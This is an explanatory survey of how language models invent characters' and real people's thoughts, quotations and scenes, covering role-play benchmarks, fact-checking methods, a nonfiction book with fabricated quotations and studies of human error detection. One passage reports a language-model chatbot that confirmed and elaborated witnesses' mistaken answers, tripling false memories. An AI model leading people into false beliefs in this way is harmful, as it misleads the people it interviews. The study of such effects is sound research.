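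Some journalists report a real person's thoughts without a "perhaps" because they have sources for them. In *The New Journalism* (1973), Tom Wolfe defends scenes written from a real person's point of view on the ground that the reporter can interview that person about his thoughts and emotions. Bob Woodward accepts more kinds of sources. His note to readers in *Bush at War* (2002) says that the thoughts he attributes come from the participant, a colleague with direct knowledge or the written record. The colleague is a weaker source than the participant, because he can know only what the participant told him.

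A description of a real person's thoughts doesn't prove that a text is fiction, but it needs a source. A model that drafts a founder's biography from press cuttings has no interview with her to draw on unless the cuttings include one. It could still write exactly the same sentence about her thoughts as a careful reporter who had asked her.

### Training models on invented reflections

A fictional character's thoughts can be easier to check than a real person's, because the book may state them. If the narrator says Emma Woodhouse was ashamed of something and a model plays her as proud of it, the model has made an error. But source texts contain a limited number of thoughts, and some developers have used models to generate more.

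For *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) built training data for nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a description of each figure's life, usually from Wikipedia, one piece at a time. For each piece, GPT-3.5 listed scenes that were likely to have happened, then expanded them into scripts with dialogue and the central figure's "reflections". This produced an average of about 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words per figure. The collection for Socrates, who left no writings, has 896,000 words. Shao and colleagues then trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on each collection.

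When an interviewer asked the Beethoven model about his parents, it described a father who beat him for mistakes in his playing and a mother who worked as a seamstress in Vienna and helped him in his early years there. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The error may come from the generated scenes or from LLaMA itself, but either way the detail about her work makes the answer sound more like a real memory. Shao and colleagues praise the answer for its memories and emotions, which they consider closer to those of an actual human than the vaguer replies of two other small models.

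Shao and colleagues use the term "character hallucination" more narrowly, for knowledge that the character should not have. Beethoven, for example, should not know how to write a sorting program in Python. To prevent such answers, they added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per figure to the training data, in which someone presses the character about matters outside his world and he reacts with confusion. The Beethoven model answered the Python question when trained without these scenes and asked for an explanation when trained with them. GPT-3.5 also rated the interviews on a seven-point scale, but its hallucination score covered only such excess knowledge. The seamstress would count, if at all, under a separate score for memorisation.

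*ACTOR* (2026) describes CoSER, a 2025 dataset, as containing dialogues extracted from literary works, with each message combining speech, physical actions and inner thoughts. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that it covers 771 books and 17,966 characters. In the CoSER test, models improvise a conversation in character, and other models look for flaws in four areas, including fidelity to the character and consistency with the storyline. A model could lose marks for a thought that didn't suit the character, but the test has no separate score for how often the thoughts go wrong.

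Developers have applied similar methods to real writers. *Beyond Profile* (2025) presents a model of the Chinese author Lu Xun that aims to reproduce his deeper thought processes as well as his style. The model was trained to answer questions and rewrite text in his manner, and the paper describes emotional modelling and the long-term consistency of beliefs as unexplored. Lu Xun's essays are good evidence of his opinions, so a model can learn to predict what he would have said about a subject, but the essays rarely show what he was thinking on a particular evening.

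### What a character can know at a given point

*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about events in a character's own story. Its 10,895 questions place 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at specific moments in the plot. Asking Beethoven about Python is an easier test because the question comes from another century. A test like *TIMECHARA* can catch the error in which Emma dreads telling Harriet about Mr Elton a week before she has any reason to.

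GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers using a label for what the character could know at that moment. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that were consistent, on a sample of 600 questions.

| Type of question | Example | Plain prompt | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | First-year Harry, asked who his wife is | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| Past event, character absent | Hermione, asked whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak | 74.0% | 84.0% |
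| Past event, character present | Ron, asked the same question | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| General knowledge of the past | Second-year Harry, asked who Dobby is | 65.5% | 68.5% |

To produce the warnings, the same model first works out when an event took place and whether the character was there. If the event is in the character's future, a warning in the prompt instructs the model not to answer. This removed most of the answers that revealed future events. But the model sometimes got the first step wrong, and accuracy fell on events that the character had witnessed.

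Giving a model access to more of a story can make it worse at limiting a character to what they should know. When Ahn and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo retrieve passages from anywhere in the series, its score on questions about events in a character's future dropped from 46.5% to 33.5%. When they limited retrieval to earlier passages, the score rose to 50.0%.

Some of the questions ask about feelings, using the template "Tell me your feelings when" followed by an event. For example, Harry travels to school in a flying car in his second year. If the interviewer asks first-year Harry how he felt about the journey, he should say he doesn't know what the interviewer means. If the interviewer asks an older Harry, many answers are acceptable, presumably including both terror and delight, because the label for past events requires only that he not misremember what happened. A separate personality rating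 might catch a feeling wildly out of character, but it would probably miss one that suited Harry but that he never had in the book.

Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, tried to limit the influence of the model's background knowledge. Their method, RoleFact, drafts a reply with the help of passages from the script and splits it into short factual statements. It keeps every statement that the passages support. For each of the others, it asks the model $m$ times whether the story supports the statement. If the model says yes $k$ times, the statement stays when

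$$\frac{k}{m} \ge t$$

and otherwise the model rewrites the reply without it. Sadeq and colleagues chose a threshold $t$ of 0.6 after trying several values on a separate set of questions. A lower threshold let through more errors about timing, and a higher one made the replies less informative. Removing background knowledge altogether would not have helped. When they hid the names in the prompts so that the model could not recognise the story, factual precision (the share of statements that the evidence supports) fell from 0.72 to 0.56.

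The main results are for GPT-3.5, and the percentages are relative changes. On adversarial questions, such as one asking Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*, factual precision rose 18%, from 0.61 to 0.72. In interviews about particular scenes, statements that revealed later events fell 44%, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. When the model continued a dialogue from the script, the same errors fell 33%. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model, improved by only about 15% on the scene interviews.

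RoleFact would treat a thought like any other statement. If a character says he was afraid of disappointing his father and the retrieved passages don't mention it, the model votes on whether the story supports the claim. A fear typical of such a character may well get three votes out of five, even if he never has it in the story.

### Recognising a limit and ignoring it

Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these scores reflect the models of 2023 and 2024. Newer tests measure whether a model that answers out of character failed to notice the limits of the character's knowledge.

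*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It first asked each character whether they knew of something outside their world, such as a modern concept or a person from another story. In a separate run, it asked a concrete question about the same thing, with four substantive answers and an option to decline. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined only 45.2% of the concrete questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash denied knowledge 94.0% of the time and declined 64.4% of the concrete questions, while GPT-4o declined 18.9%.

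In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 recognised that a person was outside the character's world but still picked the factually correct answer about that person. When Han and colleagues had it play that person, it got a related fact right in 510 of the 519 cases, so lucky guesses explain few of these errors. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since an exam question prompts an answer more strongly than a conversation does.

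Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used free conversation and put the forbidden information in the prompt. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model understands Spanish, but the character should not be able to answer. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which allows Zhang to subtract lucky guesses:

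$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

$I(\text{target})$ is 1 if the reply mentions the fact hidden in its own scene, and $I(\text{foil})$ is 1 if it mentions the fact from the twin. Each is 0 otherwise. An average of 100 percentage points means every reply reveals the hidden fact, and zero means replies reveal no more than guessing would.

Eleven open-weight models averaged 66.7 points for speech that the character could not understand and 72.2 for speech it could not hear. When Zhang asked about the character's limits separately, most of these models stated them correctly. Among six proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point in the main tests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 35.8 in one condition. Some of the good results depended on the prompt's layout. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero in one format and 21 in another that stated the same limits.

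Models leaked nearly as much knowledge that the character lacked when Zhang asked them to act as the scene's author and write the character's line. Zhang suggests that the cause may be the fiction in their training data, which often tells the reader things the characters miss. If so, the freedom Hamburger saw in the novelist would become a fault when a model has to write as one character.

The most reliable remedy in Zhang's tests was to give the model only what the character could perceive, such as "Alex appears to put something away" instead of the full event. This reduced the average leak across the open-weight models from 60.7 points to zero.

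*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to whole novels. Its system, ReverieMem, stores each fact from the book with a list of the characters who could know it. A character could know a fact by taking part in the event, witnessing it, belonging to an organisation whose members knew it, or sharing the general knowledge of their world. If Inspector Lestrade wasn't at Baker Street to hear one of Holmes's deductions, he should not confirm it, even though it is correct.

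Tang and colleagues tested ReverieMem on 4,386 questions about eight novels. It correctly answered 68.1% of the questions that the character could answer and declined 81.2% of those that the character could not. Ordinary retrieval from the whole book correctly answered 63.8% of the first kind but declined only 10.0% of the second. When they scrambled the system's lists of who knew what, its combined score fell from 73.3 to 41.6, so the lists contributed much of the improvement.

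ReverieMem also stores a first-person memory of each scene, written by a language model, that includes what the character felt. Where the novelist left a feeling unstated, the model's account of it is a guess. Tang and colleagues checked the tagged facts against the novels by hand. The questions test access to facts, so an invented feeling would lower the score only if it led to a wrong answer.

### Plausible thoughts that never occurred

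This kind of test would catch the founder's sleepless thought if the shop failed after the launch, because she could not have known about the failure. If the shop had already failed, the test would pass the thought even if she wasn't thinking about the failure that night, because it checks only what she could have known.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the thoughts themselves in *Guess What I am Thinking*. They hid 405 passages of thought by 22 characters in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of fantasy novels, and asked models to reconstruct each one from a description of the character and the preceding text. In one passage, Cersei asks Ned Stark whether he loves his children. He wonders what he would do if another child threatened his children's lives, and prays that he will never find out. A model could easily make him angry at Cersei instead, which would fit the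 scene but not match the book.

A second set covers 211 moments, with references that GPT-4o prepared from analyses on fan websites and the researchers then filtered by hand. Five annotators rated how well the generated thoughts covered the references, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best averages were 3.2 on the first set, whose references are passages from the novels, and 4.4 on the second. Both came from a method that retrieved the character's relevant memories and predicted how others would react. Models given only the character's name and a short introduction scored at most 2.5 on the first set and 3.7 on the second.

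Models were therefore better at writing what informed readers would expect a character to think than at recovering what the author wrote. The comparison is rough, because the two sets use different moments and the fan-based references are more than three times as long. The ratings also measure coverage, so a model could add invented material to a correct thought without losing marks. The models may also have seen the novels in training, in which case even 3.2 would overstate how well they infer a character's thoughts.

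A low rating doesn't prove that a generated thought is false in the story. Xu and colleagues observe that the original passages are often accurate but incomplete. Ned may also have been angry at Cersei, and if the novel leaves that open, the model has added a detail that the novel doesn't contradict.

Three literary experts also read samples of the generated thoughts. They found them more logical than the references but less emotionally complex, and better at expressing open anger or fear than suppressed guilt or conflicted loyalty. Similarly, models did worst on opinions and inner states in Sui's test on archival timelines. A biographer who relied on a model might therefore give the founder a clear fear of failure when her feelings were mixed, perhaps including some guilt at succeeding where her father had not.

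An inaccurate thought can still be useful as an intermediate step. When Claude 3.5 wrote out a character's thoughts before predicting the character's decision in the book, its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.4% with the best method. A developer could leave such thoughts out of the finished text. Xu and colleagues say their work should not be used to analyze the psychology of real people.

No published study appears to have separately measured how many of the thoughts that models invent for real people are false. Renze's audit gave one verdict per scene and did not assess each thought. Researchers could test this directly with private diaries that no model has seen. They would give a model the documented events of a day, ask it for the diarist's thoughts and compare its answer with the entry. Even then, they could confirm only the thoughts that the diarist wrote down.

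## Why readers and editors miss it

In May 2026 the media executive Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about how artificial intelligence affects truth. Within a week he had to admit that some of its quotations were false. The New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*). Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and said so in the acknowledgments.

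The author and his editors did not catch these quotations, even though a quotation should be easier to check than a private thought or an undocumented evening, because it claims that somebody said or wrote particular words. The likely reasons for this also apply to invented scenes in memoirs. Experiments support some of these reasons, but others rest only on argument or on one person's account.

### Quotations that survived the edit

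The book quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that an advanced language model is like a mirror, "polished and articulate, but ultimately empty behind the surface". Swisher told The New York Times that she never said it. The book also attributes two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett said that they don't appear in her book and that they get the science wrong. In one, emotions are more than "reactions to truth", but Barrett says that emotions are not reactions at all.

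Other quotations were partly genuine. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had written the first half of one sentence but did not recognise the second half. He said the ideas in all the quotations the newspaper showed him agreed with his work. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, thought hers was either a hallucination or a misattribution. She had said the words, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. Even the person quoted may not remember their own words, in which case a recording or a printed page is better evidence.

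The newspaper contacted the people quoted, but anyone with a copy of Barrett's book could have searched it for the two quotations. Swisher has published and broadcast so much that failing to find her quotation would not have shown it was false, so her denial is the best evidence. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recalls that the reporter first asked about a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nobody could ask an unnamed researcher to confirm the words, so checking them depended on Rosenbaum having a source.

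Rosenbaum writes that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that he later found 26 faulty quotations. His editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught obvious problems such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some errors that "read cleanly". He also says that an AI tool "fixed" some quotations during the editing. If so, some of the 26 may have been accurate in early drafts, and the editors would have had fewer than five rounds to catch those errors. This is Rosenbaum's own explanation of his mistakes, and only the successive drafts could show when each quotation changed.

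What editors look for matters more than how many rounds of editing a book gets. A line editor works on clarity, rhythm and tone. A copy-editor corrects grammar and usually keeps a list of names, ages and dates to keep the book consistent. A proofreader looks for mistakes in the typeset pages. None of them normally confirms that a quoted person said the words or that a remembered event happened. Book publishers commonly leave that fact-checking to the author.

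A copy-editor who keeps a good list of story details would notice that a character who lost an arm in chapter three has two in chapter nine. The list would not help an editor catch the kindly older worker invented for the granddaughter's chapter about the cotton mill, because she contradicts nothing on it. A line editor might even make her more convincing by cutting a clumsy phrase from her dialogue.

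### Real names and smooth sentences

Real names may make the invented scenes of grounded drift more believable. Rosenbaum's false quotations had a similar advantage because they were attributed to real experts who had written about the subject. But neither case tests this, and no published experiment appears to have shown readers the same invented scene with and without real names.

The closest evidence comes from research on how people judge short claims. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to decide quickly whether a claim such as "This famous person is alive" was true. Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which gave no clue to the answer. For unfamiliar names, the photograph made people more likely to accept the claim, whether it said the person was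 alive or dead. Short verbal descriptions also made claims more believable.

This suggests that a detail can make a claim feel true without being evidence for it. Naming a real employer may likewise make an invented late night at the office feel true. But the people in the experiment made snap decisions about strangers, while an editor has weeks with a manuscript and can ask the author questions.

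A model's invented details are also easy to miss because they read as fluently as the facts around them, with nothing to prompt a query. A human ghostwriter who doesn't know what happened often leaves a blank, a vague sentence or a note to check the date, and an editor can query any of these.

Erickson and Mattson (1981) found in *From Words to Meaning* that readers can miss an error even when they know the truth. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah. The mistake is easy to miss because Moses is also a biblical figure, and people are much more likely to notice a name that has little in common with Noah.

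Models generate likely words, so their errors will often fit the surrounding text as well as Moses fits a question about the ark. This agrees with Rosenbaum's remark about errors that read cleanly. But it is an inference that people miss errors in a generated chapter for the same reason they miss the one in a one-sentence trick question. To test this properly, researchers could plant equally false details in the same memoir, some typical of such stories and some odd, and compare how many of each kind editors query.

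### Readers who expect invention

Novel readers expect to read about things that never happened. They don't stop to verify each one, because that would spoil the story and usually serve no purpose. The same habit may lead them to accept unchecked statements about the real world, or to overlook contradictions inside the story.

Experiments support the first of these possibilities. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing some false statements about the world, then take a general-knowledge test. The readers gave some of the false statements as answers. In *Learning Errors from Fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) found that readers still repeated some errors even when warned beforehand that the stories might contain them. These experiments measure what people learn from fiction, which is not quite the same as whether they would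 notice an invented event in a memoir.

Audiences also tolerate contradictions in some famous stories, though these are only individual examples. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), a study of plot holes, mentions the film *Citizen Kane*. Reporters in the film try to explain a man's dying word, but he seems to have died alone, so it is unclear who heard it. The story depends on the word being known, and a viewer who wants to learn what it means has little reason to object.

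Ahuja and colleagues also ran four models on unaltered older short stories from published collections, and the models reported continuity errors in some of them. People judged 145 of these reports, and a majority of the judges accepted 17 as legitimate. The share of reports accepted ranged from 4% for one model to 23% for another. Some of the 17 may concern the same story, but at least a few contradictions had apparently stayed in print despite whatever editing the stories received.

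Readers of memoir take the events as real but usually accept that the author has reconstructed dialogue, since few people can remember a conversation from 40 years ago word for word. An invented remark from the older worker at the mill could pass as an ordinary reconstruction, and the reader may then also believe that the worker existed. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested how far readers' tolerance for reconstructed dialogue extends to events and people.

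### Looking for contradictions on purpose

Most of the readers in these examples were not looking for errors, but two studies have measured what people find when they look for contradictions.

Ahuja and colleagues built their test from old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and historical fiction. They used language models to pick a fact from the opening of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rewritten later parts. In one story, "Old Man Eckert" lives alone and never speaks of his own affairs. In a sentence added after he disappears, the neighbours exchange theories based on "the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years". The sentence sounds natural because people in a village tale usually share stories.

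At least three annotators reviewed each proposed error alongside an explanation, and about 70% of the altered stories passed. The final collection has 207 altered and 207 unaltered stories, averaging 731 words. For the human baseline, nine undergraduates studying English read a sample of 50 stories, with three responses per story. They had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error and identify the sentences that contradicted each other.

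The students correctly judged whether a story contained an error about 76% of the time. When they reported an error, they were right in 84% of cases (precision), but they caught only 64% of the altered stories (recall). They scored 0.68 on the full task, which gave credit for an altered story only if they correctly identified at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. A reader who always answered "no error" would score 0.50, because half the stories have no planted error.

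The students missed about a third of the altered stories, although annotators had agreed that the errors were real when shown them. The conditions were favourable. The students knew what to look for, the stories were only two or three pages long, and they earned $5 for a task meant to take about 15 minutes, with a 30% bonus for high accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues observe that people mostly overlooked details and seldom misunderstood the story, and suggest that limited working memory is the reason. They did not vary the demands on memory, so that explanation remains untested. They also have no human baseline for their longer stories.

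### A thousand planted errors

The second study, *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used longer texts and professional writers. The researchers had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies, divided equally among five categories. Two web novelists studied the categories, then independently read each story in full and recorded both halves of every contradiction they noticed, with a short explanation. The researchers compared the novelists' results with those of their automated checker, a language model that looks for each category of error.

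The checker found 550 of the planted errors, or 55.0%. Li and colleagues report in the text of the paper that humans found 171, or 17.1%, but their detailed table gives an average of 138.5 for the two writers. They do not explain the difference. The higher figure may be the better writer's result.

| Category | Planted | Found by the checker | Found by the writers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 200 | 121 | 48.5 |
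| Timeline and plot | 200 | 120 | 40.5 |
| World and setting | 200 | 114 | 18.0 |
| Narrative and style | 200 | 70 | 18.0 |
| Facts and details | 200 | 125 | 13.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 138.5 |

The writers did worst on facts and details, such as eye colour, names and quantities. These details rarely affect the plot, so a reader who is following it can easily forget them.

The paper also compares the results by F1, a score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

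$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a high score requires both. A reader who correctly reported one of 1,000 errors and nothing else would have perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.002. The checker had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550, for an F1 of 0.678. The writers' F1 is 0.281 in the text, but the table lists their average precision as 0.660 and their recall as 0.139, with an F1 of 0.229.

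On either count, the checker found at least three times as many planted errors as the writers did. Li and colleagues conclude that automated evaluation is more comprehensive and reliable than manual judgment. But the writers finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story, and that pace makes the comparison hard to interpret.

The paper does not give the length of the 200 stories, but stories by the same Qwen3 model in the main part of the study average 5,424 words. If the test stories were that long, they would total about 1.08 million words. A research review by Brysbaert (2019), *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, puts the average silent reading speed for English fiction at 260 words a minute. At that speed, each writer would have needed almost 70 hours to read the stories once, which is more than the 48 hours in two days. The pay would have come to less than $3 an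 hour, not counting time spent writing down the errors.

The test stories may have been shorter. A writer reading at ordinary speed for two ten-hour days could finish all 200 only if the stories averaged no more than about 1,560 words, and would have no time to take notes or turn back to compare passages. The students in the other study had about 15 minutes to read 731 words, so they could read at less than a fifth of ordinary speed. Unless the test stories were very short, the two writers must have skimmed, and their score partly reflects how much they had to skim.

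The scoring is also weak because Li and colleagues report no check that the 1,000 planted errors were real contradictions. Ahuja and colleagues rejected about 30% of theirs after human review. If the same share of the planted errors in the 200 stories were faulty, 700 would remain, and 171 correct finds would still be only 24% of them. Faulty planted errors alone therefore can't explain the low human score.

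The model that wrote the stories may also have contradicted itself by accident. On average, the writers flagged 71.5 problems that were not on the list of planted errors, and the checker flagged 72. The scoring counts all of these as false alarms, but some may have been real contradictions, in which case both the writers and the checker were more precise than their scores indicate.

Another limitation is that a model planted the errors, using the same five categories that the checker then searched for. Errors that people make over months of drafting may be subtler, such as a minor character who gradually becomes younger. The experiment also tested only two web novelists, whose job is to write stories rather than check them. A copy-editor who listed every name, age and date might do much better on facts and details. The experiment is good evidence that professional writers in a hurry miss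 most contradictions in generated stories, but it provides little evidence of how careful editors would do.

### How far apart the two halves are

Two statements that contradict each other may each look fine alone. If a character has blue eyes on page 10 and green ones on page 60, a reader has to remember page 10 to notice. In the generated stories that Li and colleagues analysed, most of the kinds of contradiction they measured appeared about a quarter of the story's length or more after the original fact, which is roughly 2,000 words or more in an 8,000-word story.

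Such distances seem likely to make errors harder to catch, but neither study tested this on people by comparing close pairs with distant ones. Distance may not be the whole explanation. Sudden shifts in narrative perspective, such as from "I" to "he", usually happen within a short stretch of text, yet they belong to narrative and style, a category where the two writers found only 18 of 200 errors on average. The writers may not have regarded a change of tone or viewpoint as an error, or they may have read too fast to see it. The students also missed contradictions in stories short enough to reread in three minutes.

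In a simple, direct test, researchers could make three versions of one story, with the second half of the same contradiction in the next paragraph, in the next chapter, or at the end. They would give each version to different readers and allow enough time for careful reading.

### When only the subject knows

Careful reading cannot expose an evening that the model invented if the invention contradicts nothing. When the only evidence is the subject's memory, as it was for the questions that Renze answered herself, an editor can find the error only by asking the subject.

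However, the draft may influence her memory. In the laboratory study that Renze cites, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions on a survey form, while others talked to a scripted chatbot or one based on a language model. A control group did none of these. Five of the questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot.

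That question works by presupposition, like the founder's "failed shop". Anyone who answers yes or no about the camera has left the mention of the car unchallenged. The chatbot based on a language model could then confirm a mistaken answer and elaborate on it. People interviewed by this chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The interview misled them on 36.4% of their answers to the misleading questions. A week later they had no fewer false memories, and they were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

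A model that interviews someone for a family history could make the same kind of suggestion. The question "How did your grandmother feel when the older worker tied back her hair?" assumes that there was an older worker and that the gesture happened. But the experiment tested memory of a short video about strangers, and the researchers chose the false details on purpose, so it does not show how often an ordinary memoir chatbot would mislead people about their own past.

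An older experiment is closer to the situation of someone reading a draft about her own life. For *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people written accounts of four childhood events, three of them true and supplied by relatives. The researchers invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, using plausible details from the family. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the false event at least partly, and six still did in later interviews. Most people did not accept the story, and "partly" can include a vague impression. Some participants may also really have been lost as children without the relative knowing.

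The false accounts in that experiment resembled grounded drift because they combined an event that never happened with a real family and a familiar place. But the participants believed the story came from a relative, and a client might be less likely to believe a chapter she knows a model wrote. No published experiment appears to have tested generated memoir chapters in this way.

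## Checking a story against its source

When a model has turned a research paper, a trial transcript or a diary into a story, an editor can use a program to compare the story with its source. Most such programs split the story into short claims, search the source for passages relevant to each claim, and decide whether those passages support it.

Checking each claim separately gives more detailed results than judging a whole scene. Renze's audit gave each entry one verdict, even when the entry combined a real employer with an uncorroborated night at the office. A claim-by-claim checker would accept the employer and mark the night as unsupported.

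### FActScore and later methods

The best-known version of this procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score of a biography $y$ is the share of its atomic facts that the reference supports:

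$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts, $C$ is the reference (in this case Wikipedia), and the term in the sum is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. If Wikipedia supports 21 of the 35 facts in a biography, the biography scores 0.60. A model's overall score is its average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. When people checked the facts, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden.

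A low score doesn't mean that the unsupported facts are false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Some conflicted with Wikipedia, such as a date that was three years off. Others were absent from it. For example, the model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which isn't on his Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues count this as a contradiction, reasoning that a page would normally mention such a fact if it were true. That assumption is fair for an actor's main films but weaker for his donations, and it can't help check what he was thinking one evening.

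Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, adds the atomic fact and asks a language model "True or False?". The best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, though no single variant was best for every model. But these are overall scores, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Even random verdicts came within 7.5 points of the human score for one model and 8.3 for another. An editor needs to know which sentence is wrong, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic version is less dependable on individual facts. When ChatGPT did the checking, it erred mostly by accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support.

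Researchers still use the method, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends such checks to video and also concludes that the right unit to check is a claim smaller than a sentence. It is less clear how well automatic checking works in general. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 models and found "concerning gaps". Evaluation by a language model, particularly GPT-4, gave the best overall results.

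Later methods mostly change how a program chooses and prepares the claims. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, such as by replacing "she" with a name. VeriScore, from the same year, can skip sentences that contain no verifiable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compare both with their own method, Claimify, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Claimify uses a language model in three stages. It first drops sentences with nothing to verify and trims the unverifiable parts from others. It then looks for ambiguous wording, and drops the sentence if the context doesn't settle the meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into claims.

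### Deciding what counts as a claim

FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues say the method isn't suitable for facts that are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, and stories contain many such facts.

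A program might split a sentence about the scientist from the first section, "She knew at once that she had been wrong, and she dreaded telling anyone", into three claims. Her paper supports the claim that she had been wrong, contradicts "at once" and doesn't mention the dread. FActScore would give the sentence 1/3, treating the dread the same way as the error about timing. That score is too low if the writer had permission to imagine the scientist's feelings.

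A method with a selection stage might remove the dread before checking, because a private feeling can't be verified against the paper. The score would then rise to 1/2, and the editor would never see that the model had attributed a feeling to a real person. *MedScore* (2025), a checker for medical answers, explicitly excludes accounts of a patient's or doctor's experience, and expressions of sympathy, as unverifiable. This rule makes sense for medical advice, where a sentence like "I'm sorry you're in pain" doesn't need fact-checking, but in a memoir or a dramatised paper it would exclude most of the inner monologue.

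Ambiguity causes a similar loss. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes a man talking about the support he received in his career and ends with a remark on the value of mentorship, which could be his own or the writer's. Fiction writers use this ambiguity on purpose. "Tomorrow she would end up like Dad" can be the character's fear or the narrator's forecast, and a program that drops sentences it can't resolve might drop this one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise lets its program answer "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". These labels show why a sentence went unchecked, but not whether it was a harmless flourish or an invented memory.

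Metaphors also need checking, though not word by word. A story might describe the protein shell of a virus as an invisibility cloak. This is false if taken literally, but a program that ignores figurative language will miss cases where the metaphor is misleading, such as when the paper found that immune cells recognise the shell easily.

People find it hard to agree on which sentences make factual claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and reached 0.72 after the annotators discussed their differences. Agreement would probably be lower on stories than on these informative answers, which were based on web searches.

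### Six detectors and 76 science stories

*Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) tested existing hallucination detectors on stories with a known source. The stories came from a system that rewrites scientific papers as narratives for different kinds of reader. Qwen2.5-7B divides a paper into a five-part outline, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B expands each part into a narrative. The prompts discourage invented names, numbers and references but allow simplification and added context. The training and test material came from 62 papers and 190 human-written stories. The researchers evaluated 76 generated stories and compared six ways of finding hallucinations.

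The crudest detector treats every capitalised word in the story as a possible name and flags it if the paper doesn't contain it. It flags "AI" as a hallucination if the paper only uses "Artificial Intelligence". It also flags plurals and possessives of words in the paper, and metaphors capitalised for emphasis.

Named-entity matching is more selective. It uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find the names of people and organisations in the story, then checks whether the same names appear in the paper. It caught invented authors and institutions, the hallucinations Argese and colleagues noticed most often in their stories. But it can't catch a wrong finding, an invented dataset or a false statement about cause and effect, because none of these is a person or an organisation.

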